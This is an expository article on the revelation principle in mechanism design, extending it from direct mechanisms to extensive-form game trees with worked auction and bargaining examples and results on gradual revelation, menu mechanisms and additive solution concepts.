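# The revelation principle for extensive-form mechanisms

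## Mechanisms, types and the classical revelation principle

The revelation principle is a theorem of mechanism design, the branch of economic theory that studies how a designer should choose the rules of a game when the players know things she does not. For example, a seller does not know what bidders would pay, and a government does not know how much residents value a new bridge. According to the principle, a designer who can achieve an outcome in equilibrium under any set of rules can also achieve it by asking the players to report their private information, under rules that make honest reporting an equilibrium.

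In the textbook version of the revelation principle, everyone reports once, at the same time. Many real procedures have several stages. In an ascending auction, the auctioneer calls out rising prices, bidders watch each other drop out, and a bidder's later actions may depend on what she saw earlier. Such a procedure is a game tree, and it is less obvious than the classical proof suggests that honest reports can still replace every other way of playing.

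### One object, two bidders

Suppose a seller owns a single object that two people, Ann and Bob, want. Ann knows what the object is worth to her, a number $v_A$ between 0 and 1, and Bob knows his own value $v_B$. These numbers are their *types*. An agent's type is her private information, which usually means her preferences. An outcome specifies who gets the object and how much each person pays. If Ann wins and pays $p$, her utility is $v_A - p$, and if she loses and pays nothing, it is zero.

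A *social choice function* assigns an outcome to every profile of types, here to every pair $(v_A, v_B)$. One such function gives the object to whoever values it more and charges the winner the other bidder's value. Another chooses the winner in the same way but charges half the winner's own value. The seller cannot apply either function directly, because she does not know the two values. She can only choose a *mechanism*, a game whose end points are outcomes, and let Ann and Bob play it. In a first-price auction, for example, both submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid.

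Other auctions unfold over time. Brown University's lecture notes *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025) describe the Japanese auction, in which the price rises in small steps of size $\epsilon$. At each step the auctioneer asks the bidders whether they are still interested, and the sale ends when at most one is. This is an *extensive-form mechanism*, which is a game tree. A *history* is a point in the tree, given by the moves that lead to it, such as "both said yes at $\epsilon$, and Ann has just said yes at $2\epsilon$". At every history before the end, one agent moves.

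If Ann and Bob answer at the same moment, the tree can still have Bob moving after Ann, provided that he has not heard her. Bob then cannot tell the history in which she has just said yes from the one in which she has just said no. The two histories together form an *information set*, a set of histories that the agent who moves there cannot tell apart. Throughout, agents have *perfect recall*: they never forget what they knew or did. When the auctioneer reaches $3\epsilon$, Bob still knows that he accepted $\epsilon$ and $2\epsilon$. (A firm that sent a new and uninformed clerk to every round would not have perfect recall.)

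A complete plan of play specifies one action for each information set at which the agent might have to move. A *type-strategy* is a function that assigns such a plan to each type of an agent. "Say yes as long as the price is no higher than my value" is a type-strategy for the Japanese auction, and "bid half my value" is one for the first-price auction.

Let $\theta_i$ be agent $i$'s type, $\theta$ the profile of all agents' types, $\theta_{-i}$ the types of everyone except $i$, and $\sigma_i$ agent $i$'s type-strategy. Let $g(s)$ be the mechanism's outcome when the agents follow the plans $s$. A mechanism and a type-strategy profile $\sigma$ *implement* a social choice function $f$ if $g(\sigma(\theta)) = f(\theta)$ at every type profile and $\sigma$ satisfies the chosen *solution concept*, the standard that a type-strategy profile must meet.

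### Three standards

The classical principle concerns three solution concepts. Let $u_i(x, \theta)$ be agent $i$'s utility from outcome $x$. This utility can depend on other agents' types, as when Bob knows something about the object that would change how much Ann values it.

A type-strategy is *dominant* if it is a best choice whatever plans the others follow:

$$u_i\big(g(\sigma_i(\theta_i), s_{-i}), \theta\big) \ \ge\ u_i\big(g(s_i, s_{-i}), \theta\big) \quad \text{for all } \theta,\ s_i,\ s_{-i}.$$

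A profile is an *ex post equilibrium* if each agent would stick to her plan even after learning everyone's type, as long as the others follow their type-strategies:

$$u_i\big(g(\sigma_i(\theta_i), \sigma_{-i}(\theta_{-i})), \theta\big) \ \ge\ u_i\big(g(s_i, \sigma_{-i}(\theta_{-i})), \theta\big) \quad \text{for all } \theta,\ s_i.$$

In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* the plan only has to be best on average, given what the agent believes about the others' types when she knows her own:

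$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(g(\sigma_i(\theta_i), \sigma_{-i}(\theta_{-i})), \theta) \mid \theta_i\big] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[u_i(g(s_i, \sigma_{-i}(\theta_{-i})), \theta) \mid \theta_i\big] \quad \text{for all } \theta_i,\ s_i.$$

Each inequality has to hold for every agent, and each standard implies the next.

In a *direct mechanism*, each agent reports a type once, all agents report simultaneously, and the meaning of truth-telling is unambiguous. *Stable Mechanisms* (2026) defines it as the identity map, under which an agent of type $\theta_i$ reports $\theta_i$. A direct mechanism is incentive compatible under a given solution concept if truth-telling satisfies that concept. When truth-telling is a dominant strategy, the social choice function is *strategy-proof*.

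### The principle and its proof

By the classical revelation principle, if some mechanism and some type-strategy profile implement $f$ in dominant strategies, ex post equilibrium or Bayesian Nash equilibrium, then a direct mechanism with truth-telling implements $f$ under the same solution concept.

The proof is a construction. The designer takes the original mechanism and its type-strategy profile $\sigma$ and asks every agent for her type. When agent $i$ reports $\hat\theta_i$, the designer looks up the plan $\sigma_i(\hat\theta_i)$ and plays it on her behalf. The designer does the same for everyone, and the resulting outcome is final. In symbols, the new mechanism is

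$$h(\hat\theta) = g\big(\sigma_1(\hat\theta_1), \dots, \sigma_n(\hat\theta_n)\big).$$

If all agents are honest, the outcome is $g(\sigma(\theta))$, which is $f(\theta)$ by assumption. It remains to check that honesty is in their interest. Suppose that Ann's type is $\theta_i$ and that she considers reporting $\hat\theta_i$ instead. The designer would then play $\sigma_i(\hat\theta_i)$ for her. But Ann could have chosen that plan herself in the original game, and it did not pay there, because $\sigma_i(\theta_i)$ was at least as good for her as any other plan. For the Bayesian case the whole argument fits in one line:

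$$\mathbb{E}[u_i(h(\theta_i, \theta_{-i}), \theta) \mid \theta_i] = \mathbb{E}[u_i(g(\sigma_i(\theta_i), \sigma_{-i}(\theta_{-i})), \theta) \mid \theta_i] \ge \mathbb{E}[u_i(g(\sigma_i(\hat\theta_i), \sigma_{-i}(\theta_{-i})), \theta) \mid \theta_i] = \mathbb{E}[u_i(h(\hat\theta_i, \theta_{-i}), \theta) \mid \theta_i].$$

The proof for ex post equilibrium is the same without the expectations. For dominance, the designer turns whatever the others report into some plans, and Ann's plan $\sigma_i(\theta_i)$ is best against all plans, so she does best to report truthfully. Myerson (2007) gives the reason in his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*: "nobody can gain by lying to himself or disobeying his own optimal strategy".

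Ann also has fewer ways to deviate in the direct mechanism. She can choose only among the plans that $\sigma_i$ assigns to her possible types, whereas in the original game she could choose any plan.

### The first-price auction, converted

Suppose Ann and Bob bid in a first-price auction, and their values are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$. A bidder who bids her own value gains nothing if she wins, so she does better to bid less. If Bob bids half his value, his bids are uniform on $[0, \tfrac12]$, and a bid of $b$ in that range beats his with probability $2b$. If Ann's value is $v$, her expected gain is $(v - b) \cdot 2b$, which is largest at $b = v/2$. Bidding above $\tfrac12$ would only raise the price she pays, since a bid of $\tfrac12$ already wins with certainty. Bob's problem is the same as Ann's, so it is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium for both to bid half their values.

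The direct mechanism asks for values, halves them, and runs the first-price auction on the halves. In other words, the higher report wins and a winner who reported $r$ pays $r/2$. If Bob is honest, Ann wins with probability $r$ and expects

$$\Big(v - \frac{r}{2}\Big)\, r,$$

whose derivative, $v - r$, is zero at $r = v$. With a value of 0.8 she expects 0.32 from the truth, and 0.30 from reporting either 0.6 or 1. The bidders still pay less than their values, but the designer now does the shading for them.

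Truth-telling is optimal here only on average over Bob's possible values. If Ann, whose value is 0.8, knew that Bob's value was 0.2, she would report 0.21 and pay 0.105 instead of the 0.4 she would pay by reporting truthfully. Truth-telling is therefore a Bayesian Nash equilibrium but not an ex post equilibrium. The revelation principle preserves the solution concept of the original game but does not strengthen it.

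The Brown University notes give an example of the conversion under dominance. In the original auction, the highest bidder wins and pays twice the second-highest bid. A bidder with value $v$ wants to win exactly when twice the best rival bid is below $v$, so bidding $v/2$ is dominant. If the designer halves the reports on the bidders' behalf, the winner pays the second-highest report. This is the ordinary second-price auction, in which honesty is dominant.

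### What the theorem is good for

The revelation principle is mainly used to establish what no mechanism can do. If no incentive-compatible direct mechanism implements a function, no other mechanism can implement it either.

Myerson illustrates this with an object worth \$0 or \$80 to the seller and \$100 or \$20 to the buyer, where the two values are independent and each is equally likely to be high or low. Trade can benefit both unless the seller's value is \$80 and the buyer's is \$20. A natural plan is to trade in the other three cases at the price halfway between the two values. A seller whose value is \$0 then expects to gain \$30 by reporting it honestly but \$45 by claiming \$80, because a buyer whose value is \$100 would pay \$90. The plan is therefore not incentive compatible, so no haggling procedure has it as an equilibrium outcome.

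Myerson considers plans that treat the two sides alike and always let a seller with value 0 and a buyer with value 100 trade at \$50. Let $q$ be the probability of trade when only one party is eager (a seller at 0 or a buyer at 100), and let $y$ be the eager party's profit in that case. The parties report honestly only if $q \le 25/(50 - y)$, and the reluctant party takes part only if $y \le 20$. The revelation principle lets us use these inequalities instead of searching through every conceivable form of bargaining, and they show that the highest possible $q$ is $5/6$.

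### Who proved what

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved a negative result about voting. A game form is a game without utilities attached to its outcomes, and he showed that only a trivial one can guarantee every player a dominant strategy whatever her preferences are. With three or more possible outcomes, "trivial" means that one player is a dictator. The result doesn't apply to auctions, because bidders' preferences are restricted in that everyone would rather pay less. The revelation principle appears as a step in the proof. According to Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, Gibbard picks a dominant strategy $\sigma_i(P_i)$ for each preference ordering $P_i$ and studies the composite $v = g \circ \sigma$, which maps preferences directly to outcomes. This composite is the mechanism $h$ above. His strategies may also be contingency plans, so the argument covers games with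 more than one round.

Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, stated the result as a theorem in its own right, once for dominant strategies and once for Bayesian equilibrium. They also showed that truth-telling implements a rule in Bayesian equilibrium under all possible beliefs exactly when it does so in dominant strategies. Several others, including Myerson (1979), reached the Bayesian version independently at about the same time. Myerson (1982) added actions that nobody else can observe, such as how hard a manager works. A neutral mediator collects private reports and sends each agent a private recommendation, and in equilibrium the agents report honestly and follow their recommendations. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper for that year's economics prize, credits Gibbard with the first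 version and Myerson with the most general one.

### What the proof takes for granted

The construction assumes that the designer commits to playing the promised plans, even after she has learned everything she wanted to know from the reports. A seller who has learned that Ann values the object at 0.8 might prefer to charge her 0.79. People may anticipate this, and badger (2014), in *Incentive compatibility and the Revelation Principle*, lists distrust of the operator among the reasons why direct mechanisms are rare in practice, along with privacy and the complexity of a full type.

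The classical setting also has only one designer. With two sellers, Ann knows what the rival seller has told her, but a report of her taste for the object leaves that out. In *Keeping the Agents in the Dark*, Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2025) study competing principals who tell different agents different things about how their mechanisms work.

In addition, any type can send any report, including the true one. The proof compares payoffs from outcomes alone, so lying does not in itself reduce a type's payoff. This comparison changes when some types need a document or a test result to support their reports.

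The theorem reproduces only the equilibrium $\sigma$ that the designer started with, and the new mechanism may have other equilibria that the old one lacked. Dasgupta and colleagues give an example under dominance, and for this reason they reserve the word "implement" for mechanisms in which every equilibrium gives an acceptable outcome. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) calls the result a "principle of optimism".

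Those four premises matter most for what follows, but the Bayesian version needs two more. First, the designer has to know the agents' beliefs to compute the plans she plays for them. Halving the reports is right for two bidders with uniform values but wrong for most other distributions, whereas in an actual first-price auction the bidders calculate their own bids. Second, the agents have to maximise expected utility. *Mechanism Design for Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents* (2021) considers agents who instead follow cumulative prospect theory, a model of choice that treats gains and losses differently and distorts probabilities. It gives an example in which an indirect mechanism implements a rule in Bayesian Nash equilibrium, but truth-telling in a direct mechanism does not.

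### From one report to a tree

In one sense the simulation proof already covers game trees. The seller can ask Ann and Bob for their values, run the Japanese auction in her office with the plans they would have followed, and announce who won. But this removes the tree, so Ann no longer sees whether Bob is still in at $3\epsilon$ and has no chance to reconsider. The three inequalities above compare complete plans from the start of the game, so this loss does not affect them. It would matter under a solution concept that evaluates behaviour at each information set.

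A designer may also be unable to collect all reports privately and simultaneously, and a player who would otherwise have been honest may then gain by lying. In Myerson's bargaining example with $q = 5/6$ and $y = 20$, a seller with value 0 is willing to report honestly if he has not heard the buyer's report. If he first learns that the buyer reported 100, honesty earns him \$50, while claiming 80 earns him $\tfrac56 \times 80$, about \$67.

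One response, taken in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (2016), is to keep the tree and let people reveal their types in stages. When a game tree and a type-strategy profile together implement a social choice function, the general question is whether a designer can always replace them with a mechanism in which the profile is truth-telling.

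## What truth-telling means in a game tree

In a direct mechanism, a report names a type, so it is either true or false. But a bidder in a clock auction who says "I'm staying in" makes no claim about her value. We can call her statement true or false only if we know which types would make it, which depends on the bidders' type-strategies as well as the rules.

Suppose Ann and Bob each value an object at 1, 2 or 3. An auctioneer calls the prices 1, 2 and 3 in turn. At each price, the auctioneer asks Bob and then Ann whether they are staying in, and each hears the other's answer. As soon as one leaves, the other wins and pays the current price. If both stay in at 3, Ann gets the object for 4. Both bidders follow the type-strategy of staying in exactly when the price is below their value. The object then goes to the bidder with the higher value, or to Ann if they tie, and the winner pays the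 other's value.

At a price of 1, Bob leaves if his value is 1 and stays in if it is 2 or 3, so "stay in" means "my value is 2 or 3". These meanings depend on his type-strategy. If Bob always left one step earlier, "stay in" would mean "my value is 3" and "leave" would mean "my value is 1 or 2". If his value were 2, he would then be telling the truth by leaving at a price of 1.

### Pruning and relabelling

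This reading works for any mechanism and any type-strategy profile $\sigma$. Let $\Theta_i$ be the set of agent $i$'s types. For a history $h$, let $\Theta_i(h)$ be the types whose plans include every move that $i$ made on the way to $h$. If $i$ has not moved yet, this is all of $\Theta_i$. Wherever $i$ moves, the designer labels each action $a$ with the types that take it:

$$\Theta_i(h, a) = \{\theta_i \in \Theta_i(h) : \sigma_i(\theta_i) \text{ takes } a \text{ at } h\}.$$

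A plan specifies exactly one action at $h$, so every type in $\Theta_i(h)$ appears in exactly one label. The designer deletes any action whose label is empty, along with everything that follows it. The remaining labels partition $\Theta_i(h)$, the set of types still possible at $h$. If only one action is left at a history, there is nothing to ask, so the designer removes the question.

In the auction, only bidders with value 3 are still in when the price reaches 3. Bob leaves at that point, so no type of Bob chooses "stay in", and the branch where Ann might pay 4 disappears. Bob's only action left is "leave", so the auctioneer doesn't need to ask him. When Ann stays in at a price of 2, she now gets the object for 3.

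The pruned tree yields the same outcome as the original at every type profile, because the designer has removed only moves that no type makes. Pruning also removes possible deviations, so it presumably does not harm incentives.

That expectation relies on perfect recall. Xiong (2024), in *Mechanism Design with Sequential-Move Games*, proves that if agents have perfect recall, the same types of the mover reach every history in an information set that survives the pruning. When Ann answers at a price of 2, her possible types are 2 and 3, whatever Bob may have done out of her sight. Her planned action therefore always leads to a history that survives.

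Without perfect recall, a player's best choice may not remain best after pruning, which removes the parts of the tree that no type reaches. In the earlier example, the firm sends a new clerk to every round. Suppose there are two rounds, and both clerks know the firm's type, but the second does not know the first answer. A high-value firm answers "left" and then "up", and a low-value firm answers "right" and then "down". The second clerk of a high-value firm cannot tell whether the first said "left" or mistakenly said "right". After "right", "up" leads to a part of the tree that no type reaches. What happens there may be why "up" is his best choice, but pruning removes it. Pruning also lets him work out the first answer, because "up" is now the only action after "left" and "down" the only one after "right".

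### The definition, in two versions

The conversion produces a *gradual revelation mechanism*. At each history $h$, each agent $i$ has a nonempty set $\Theta_i(h)$ of types that are still possible, which starts as $\Theta_i$. When $i$ moves, her actions partition $\Theta_i(h)$, and the part she picks becomes her new set, while the other agents' sets stay the same. For honest play to implement $f$, the outcome at each end point must equal $f(\theta)$ for every type profile $\theta$ that is still possible there.

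A *truth-telling strategy* $T_i$ always picks the set that contains the true type, as long as the agent has not yet excluded it:

$$\theta_i \in \Theta_i\big(h,\, T_i(\theta_i)(h)\big) \quad \text{for every } h \text{ at which } i \text{ moves and } \theta_i \in \Theta_i(h).$$

Because the actions form a partition, exactly one of them contains the agent's type. If everyone is honest, play passes through $h$ exactly when each agent's type belongs to her set at $h$.

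*Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*, by Bade and Gonczarowski, and the later *On the Dominance of Truth-telling in Gradual Mechanisms*, by Wang and Zheng (2025), agree on this much but differ over what agents may see. Bade and Gonczarowski require every information set to contain a single history, so that each agent knows all earlier moves. They also rule out consecutive moves by the same agent and moves with only one action. Finally, they require an agent who can settle every part of the outcome she cares about to do so at once and reveal her type completely.

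Wang and Zheng allow hidden and simultaneous moves. In their model, an administrator privately sends each agent forms and messages. A form lists disjoint categories of the agent's own types, which refine her previous answer. A message tells her about other agents' answers, but it can be as uninformative as the administrator likes. A direct mechanism is therefore a gradual mechanism in their sense, in which each agent gets one form and learns nothing about the others' answers. With two or more agents, it does not meet Bade and Gonczarowski's definition, because agents don't see each other's reports.

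The stricter definition serves a particular purpose. Bade and Gonczarowski work with obvious dominance, which still holds when agents see more of each other's moves, whereas ordinary dominance may not. Their conversion therefore begins with an extra step, splitting every information set into single histories, before they delete unused actions. By then every agent knows her place in the tree, so the clerk's problem cannot arise and they do not need to assume perfect recall. Wang and Zheng keep hidden moves and assume both perfect recall and a finite tree.

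### The auction as a gradual tree

After pruning, the auction has four points where someone moves. Each label in the last two columns is the set of types that take that action.

| Price and mover | Types still possible | "Leave" | "Stay in" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Bob | Ann {1,2,3}, Bob {1,2,3} | {1}: Ann wins and pays 1 | {2,3}: Ann moves |
| 1, Ann | Ann {1,2,3}, Bob {2,3} | {1}: Bob wins and pays 1 | {2,3}: the price rises to 2 |
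| 2, Bob | Ann {2,3}, Bob {2,3} | {2}: Ann wins and pays 2 | {3}: Ann moves |
| 2, Ann | Ann {2,3}, Bob {3} | {2}: Bob wins and pays 2 | {3}: Ann wins and pays 3 |

Suppose Ann's value is 2 and Bob's is 3. Bob picks {2,3}, and so does Ann. At a price of 2, Bob picks {3}. Ann then picks {2}, which ends the auction, and Bob gets the object for 2. The rule prescribes the same outcome, since Bob has the higher value and Ann's value is 2.

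If the values are the other way round, Bob leaves at a price of 2 and Ann wins. The auctioneer never learns whether Ann's value is 2 or 3, and does not need to, because Ann pays 2 either way. The nine possible pairs of values form a three-by-three grid. The tree divides this grid into five rectangles, one for each end point, and the outcome is the same throughout each rectangle.

This tree satisfies all of Bade and Gonczarowski's conditions. In a variant, Ann and Bob could write down "stay" or "leave" at each price without hearing the other's answer. Ann would then have to answer at a price of 1 even if Bob had just left, and her information set would contain two histories. Her actions would still be {1} and {2,3}. This variant implements the same rule and is a gradual mechanism under Wang and Zheng's definition, but not under Bade and Gonczarowski's. Wang and Zheng treat auctions with any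 number of bidders and values, and break ties at random. They use the same labels, with staying in at price $p$ meaning $v > p$ and leaving meaning $v = p$.

"Leave" means $v = p$ rather than $v \le p$, because the label contains only types that are still possible, and a bidder with a value below $p$ should have left earlier.

### Truth after a lie

Suppose Ann's value is 1 and she stays in at a price of 1 by mistake. Bob stays in at 2, and it is her turn. She can now pick {2}, which means leaving, or {3}, which means staying in. Leaving is clearly better for her, since staying in would get her an object worth 1 for a price of 3, but it is no more honest, because both reports of her value are false.

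Once Ann has excluded her own type, the definition of truth-telling does not restrict what she does, because it applies only where $\theta_i \in \Theta_i(h)$. Each type therefore has many truth-telling strategies, which differ only at histories that an honest agent never reaches, but both pairs of authors treat them as interchangeable.

The original type-strategy did cover Ann's situation. Under "stay in exactly when the price is below my value", a bidder with value 1 leaves at a price of 2. The conversion loses this instruction because it labels actions only with types that reach the history by following their plans. The loss does not matter for dominance or obvious dominance, because an agent who follows the truthful strategy never reaches a history that contradicts her type, so its instructions there cannot affect her payoff. It does matter for solution concepts that require sensible behaviour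 after mistakes. It also matters that Ann's type is fixed. If she later received new private information, she could at least report that part honestly.

### Acting as different types

An agent can also act like different types in different circumstances. Suppose Ann announces her value first and Bob hears it before he announces his. Bob has 27 plans, since he can give any of three answers to each of Ann's three possible announcements. Only the three plans in which he gives the same answer every time are truthful for some type. In another plan, he acts like a bidder with value 3 if Ann says 2, and like a bidder with value 1 if she says 3.

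Archbold, de Keijzer and Ventre (2023), in *Non-Obvious Manipulability in Extensive-Form Mechanisms*, call a strategy *consistent* if the agent commits to acting as a single type, and *inconsistent* otherwise. In their example, an agent with three possible types first chooses whether to act as $t_3$ or as one of $t_1$ and $t_2$. If she does not choose $t_3$, she later chooses between $t_1$ and $t_2$ at one of two points, depending on what the other agents do. Her strategy is inconsistent if she would act as $t_1$ at one of these points and as $t_2$ at the other.

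Under dominance, an agent can gain nothing from an inconsistent strategy that it couldn't gain by imitating a single type. Once the other agents' plans are fixed, any strategy the agent follows leads along one path to an end point of the tree. The agent's answers along this path are nonempty sets, each contained in the previous one, so at least one type belongs to all of them. The truthful strategy of that type leads to the same end point. As Wang and Zheng show, a check for profitable lies can therefore consider only agents who imitate one type throughout. It must still include inconsistent strategies of the *other* agents, because Bob's reaction to what Ann says may change whether honesty is best for her.

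Under other standards, an agent's evaluation of honesty can depend on whether she has to be consistent. Archbold and colleagues study mechanisms that are *not obviously manipulable*. At every question in such a mechanism, the best outcome after signalling the true type must be at least as good as the best outcome after signalling a false one, and likewise for the worst outcomes. They argue that assuming consistency loses no generality. For best outcomes, this is because an agent of type $t_1$ who has begun honestly might switch to $t_2$ later, but the best outcome from staying honest at that point must be at least as good, so the option to switch does not raise the maximum.

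They say that analogous reasoning covers the worst outcomes, but this is less clear. Suppose an agent of type $t_1$ gets 5 from acting as $t_1$, 0 from acting as $t_2$ and 3 from acting as $t_3$, whatever the others do. After an honest first answer, her worst outcome is 5 if she remains honest. If she might lie later, her worst outcome is 0, which is less than the 3 she gets from acting as $t_3$. Honesty therefore passes the worst-case test only if the test assumes that she remains honest. That seems the sensible assumption, since someone deciding whether to be honest need not fear that she will lie later.

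### Questions that always have an honest answer

Telling the truth after a lie is difficult partly because the agent is asked to choose among sets of types. Mackenzie and Zhou (2022) study *menu mechanisms*, in which an agent instead selects one item at each move from a menu of her own possible assignments, such as the objects or school places she might receive. Honesty means always selecting a favourite item from the menu and breaking ties consistently. An agent has a favourite on every menu, whatever she chose before, so she can still be honest after a lie.

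Suppose that Ann and Bob will each receive one of the objects $a$, $b$ and $c$, and Bob has priority. Ann selects an object, and then Bob takes the one he likes best. If he takes Ann's selection, she selects again from the remaining two. Ann prefers $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$, but she first selects $b$, and Bob takes it. In a gradual revelation mechanism, selecting $b$ would exclude every ranking that does not begin with $b$. She would then have to choose between the sets {$bac$} and {$bca$}, neither of which contains her true ranking $abc$. In the menu mechanism, she chooses between $a$ and $c$, and the honest answer is $a$.

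The moves are the same in both descriptions. As an answer to the menu, "$a$" stands for all three rankings that place $a$ above $c$. In the gradual description, the same move stands for only the one that also fits her earlier answer. If preferences are strict and the menus are *non-repeating*, the menu mechanism can take the gradual form. Menus are non-repeating if, for each agent, either no item she has selected reappears on a later menu or no item she has passed over does. This prevents her from contradicting an earlier answer.

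A new question would also help Ann in the clock auction. When she has value 1 and is wrongly still in at a price of 2, the auctioneer could ask whether she would rather have the object for 3 or go without it. The honest answer is to go without. (A bidder with value 3 would be indifferent, and needs a rule that tells her to take it.)

Because honesty is defined at every history, Mackenzie and Zhou can set a higher standard than dominance. They call a strategy profile an *everywhere-dominant* equilibrium if, from every history onwards, each agent's strategy is a best choice for her whatever the others have done and will do, even if she has departed from it herself. This higher standard comes with a narrower setting, in which agents care only about their own assignments.

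A selection in a general menu mechanism is only a statement about preferences, so a person may not receive the item she selects. In one of Mackenzie and Zhou's examples, two people divide two objects. The person with lower priority selects first, the other then selects and receives an object, and the first person gets what is left, which may not be the object she selected. In *Pick-an-object Mechanisms*, Bó and Hakimov (2020) consider a more restrictive class in which everyone receives her last selection.

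### One rule, many trees

A social choice function has only one direct mechanism but usually many gradual trees. A designer who questions Ann alone about her three possible values has four options. The designer can separate all three at once, or first split off any one and then distinguish the other two. With four values there are 26 options. The designer must also decide when to turn from Ann to Bob and how much each of them hears.

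The questions can also differ in kind. Under top trading cycles, a rule for exchanging objects, everyone points to the owner of her favourite object. People who form a cycle trade and leave, and the others continue. In some mechanisms for this rule, people repeatedly name their favourite among the remaining objects. Wang and Zheng analyse a different design, proposed by Chew and Wang, in which an owner first says whether her favourite is among the objects she already owns. If not, she says which other owner has it, and she names the object only once a cycle has formed. Both designs implement the same rule, and in both, people have an honest answer to every question.

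This variety makes a revelation principle for trees harder to use than the classical one. Under the classical principle, a designer can write down the incentive constraints of the direct mechanism as soon as she knows the social choice function. As Xiong points out, a theorem showing that gradual truthful reports suffice in trees only narrows the search to a smaller class of mechanisms. The designer still has to find a tree in that class in which truth-telling satisfies her solution concept.

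## Solution concepts for which one simultaneous report is enough

Under some solution concepts, if any tree implements a social choice function, the direct mechanism does too, so the designer doesn't need to search for a suitable tree. Xiong traces this to a property called *additivity*, which links how an agent judges honest reporting before she learns something about the others to how she judges it afterwards.

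### Testing honesty at one point in the tree

Suppose Ann moves at some information set of a pruned tree. She can infer from what she has seen that Bob's type lies in some set $C$, which starts as the set of all his types and shrinks as she learns more. (With several other agents, $C$ is a set of profiles of their types.) Ann considers acting as some false type from here on. Let $T(\theta_B)$ be her utility from honesty and $L(\theta_B)$ her utility from the lie when Bob is honest and has type $\theta_B$. Xiong assumes *private values*, so her utility depends only on the outcome and her own type.

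Each solution concept then supplies a test that honesty has to pass on $C$:

| Solution concept | Honesty passes on $C$ if |
|---|---|
| Perfect Bayesian equilibrium | $\sum_{\theta_B \in C} \mu(\theta_B)\,[T(\theta_B) - L(\theta_B)] \ge 0$ |
| Weak dominance | $T(\theta_B) \ge L(\theta_B)$ for every $\theta_B \in C$ |
| Max-min equilibrium | $\min_C T \ge \min_C L$ |

Here $\mu(\theta_B)$ is the probability that Ann initially assigned to $\theta_B$, given her own type. Xiong's "weak dominance" is the same as dominance in earlier sections. Max-min equilibrium describes people so averse to uncertainty that they judge every plan by its worst case.

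A solution concept is additive if, however the type profiles are divided into cells, honesty passes on the whole set whenever it passes on each cell. All three concepts in the table are additive. Under perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the sum over the whole set is the total of the cell sums, so it is nonnegative if every cell sum is. Under weak dominance, an inequality that holds for every type in every cell holds for every type. Under max-min equilibrium, for both honesty and the lie, the worst outcome overall is the worst of the cells' worst outcomes.

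### Pooling the constraints

Suppose Bob's types fall into two cells, each with probability ½. Compared with a particular lie, honesty gains Ann 3 on average in one cell and 1 in the other. If she doesn't know which cell Bob's type is in, honesty gains her

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 3 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 2.$$

If a tree reveals the cell to Ann before she answers, she is always honest only if her gain from honesty is nonnegative in both cells. In the direct mechanism, only the average gain has to be nonnegative. If the gains are 3 and −1, the average is 1, so Ann is honest in the direct mechanism. In the tree, she lies when she learns that Bob's type is in the cell where her gain is −1.

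The same thing can happen to an agent who looks only at worst cases. Suppose the worst-case payoffs in the two cells are 5 and 3 from honesty, and 1 and 4 from the lie. If she doesn't know the cell, she compares 3 with 1 and is honest. If she knows she is in the second cell, she compares 3 with 4 and lies. Under an additive concept, telling agents more can therefore only add constraints.

### From the tree to the direct mechanism

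Xiong's theorem applies to trees with perfect recall. For perfect Bayesian equilibrium, weak dominance and max-min equilibrium, such a tree can implement a social choice function if and only if honest reporting passes the test on the set of *all* the others' types, which is the condition for truth-telling in the direct mechanism.

One direction is immediate, because a direct mechanism is a tree with perfect recall. For the other direction, Xiong fixes Ann's true type and one false type, and follows two plays of the tree for each type of Bob. Ann is honest in one play and imitates the false type in the other. The two plays are identical until Ann reaches a move where her two types act differently. If she never reaches one, both plays reach the same end point. Xiong groups Bob's types by the information set at which the plays diverge, or by the end point if they never do.

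In the clock auction with values 1, 2 and 3, suppose Ann's value is 3 and she considers acting as if it were 1. If Bob's value is 1, he leaves immediately and Ann wins at a price of 1 whether she is honest or lies. If his value is 2 or 3, he stays in, and Ann stays in if she is honest but leaves if she lies. Bob's types therefore form the cells {1} and {2,3}. On {1}, the lie changes nothing. On {2,3}, Ann knows which cell Bob's value is in when she moves, so the solution concept already requires honesty to pass there. It passes because honesty gains her 1 if Bob's value is 2 and 0 if it is 3. By additivity, honesty also passes on {1,2,3}, as the direct mechanism requires.

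The cells depend on which lie Ann tells. If she acts as if her value were 2, the plays diverge only when Bob's value is 3, and the cells are {1}, {2} and {3}. The definition of additivity therefore has to cover every partition.

Perfect recall ensures that the cells do not overlap. Under perfect recall, the same types of Ann reach every history in an information set, so the two plays diverge there for every type of Bob that leads to it. If Ann forgot her own moves, she might be unable to distinguish a history that both of her types can reach from one that only one of them can reach. Some of Bob's types would then lead to the information set even though the plays had diverged earlier, so those types would belong to two cells.

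The general version of the theorem covers any additive concept that meets two further conditions. First, honesty must satisfy the concept whenever the outcome is the same whatever anyone reports, which covers the cells where the plays never diverge. Second, the evaluation of a lie must not depend on which other types take the same action as the true type. *Strong-obvious dominance*, a stricter relative of obvious dominance, violates the second condition. It allows for Ann taking the honest action now and departing from her plan later, so the evaluation depends on which other types share that action.

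Xiong wanted to know whether the best sealed-bid auction, which Myerson derived in 1981, remains the best for the seller if she can also take bids in sequence and reveal some of them along the way. The theorem implies that it does, because sealed-bid auctions can implement anything that these procedures can.

### How Xiong defines perfect Bayesian equilibrium

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium usually also restricts behaviour after a deviation. An agent at a point that equilibrium play would never reach must hold some belief about how play got there and act optimally given that belief.

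Xiong's version is more lenient. At each information set, it considers only the types of the others that could have led there if everyone followed the equilibrium, weighted by the prior. The agent's plan must do at least as well, summed over these types, as any plan that takes a different action there. Dividing the weights by their total would turn them into a proper belief but would not change which plan does better. If the information set is off path, no types could have led there, so the sum has no terms and the condition holds whatever the agent does.

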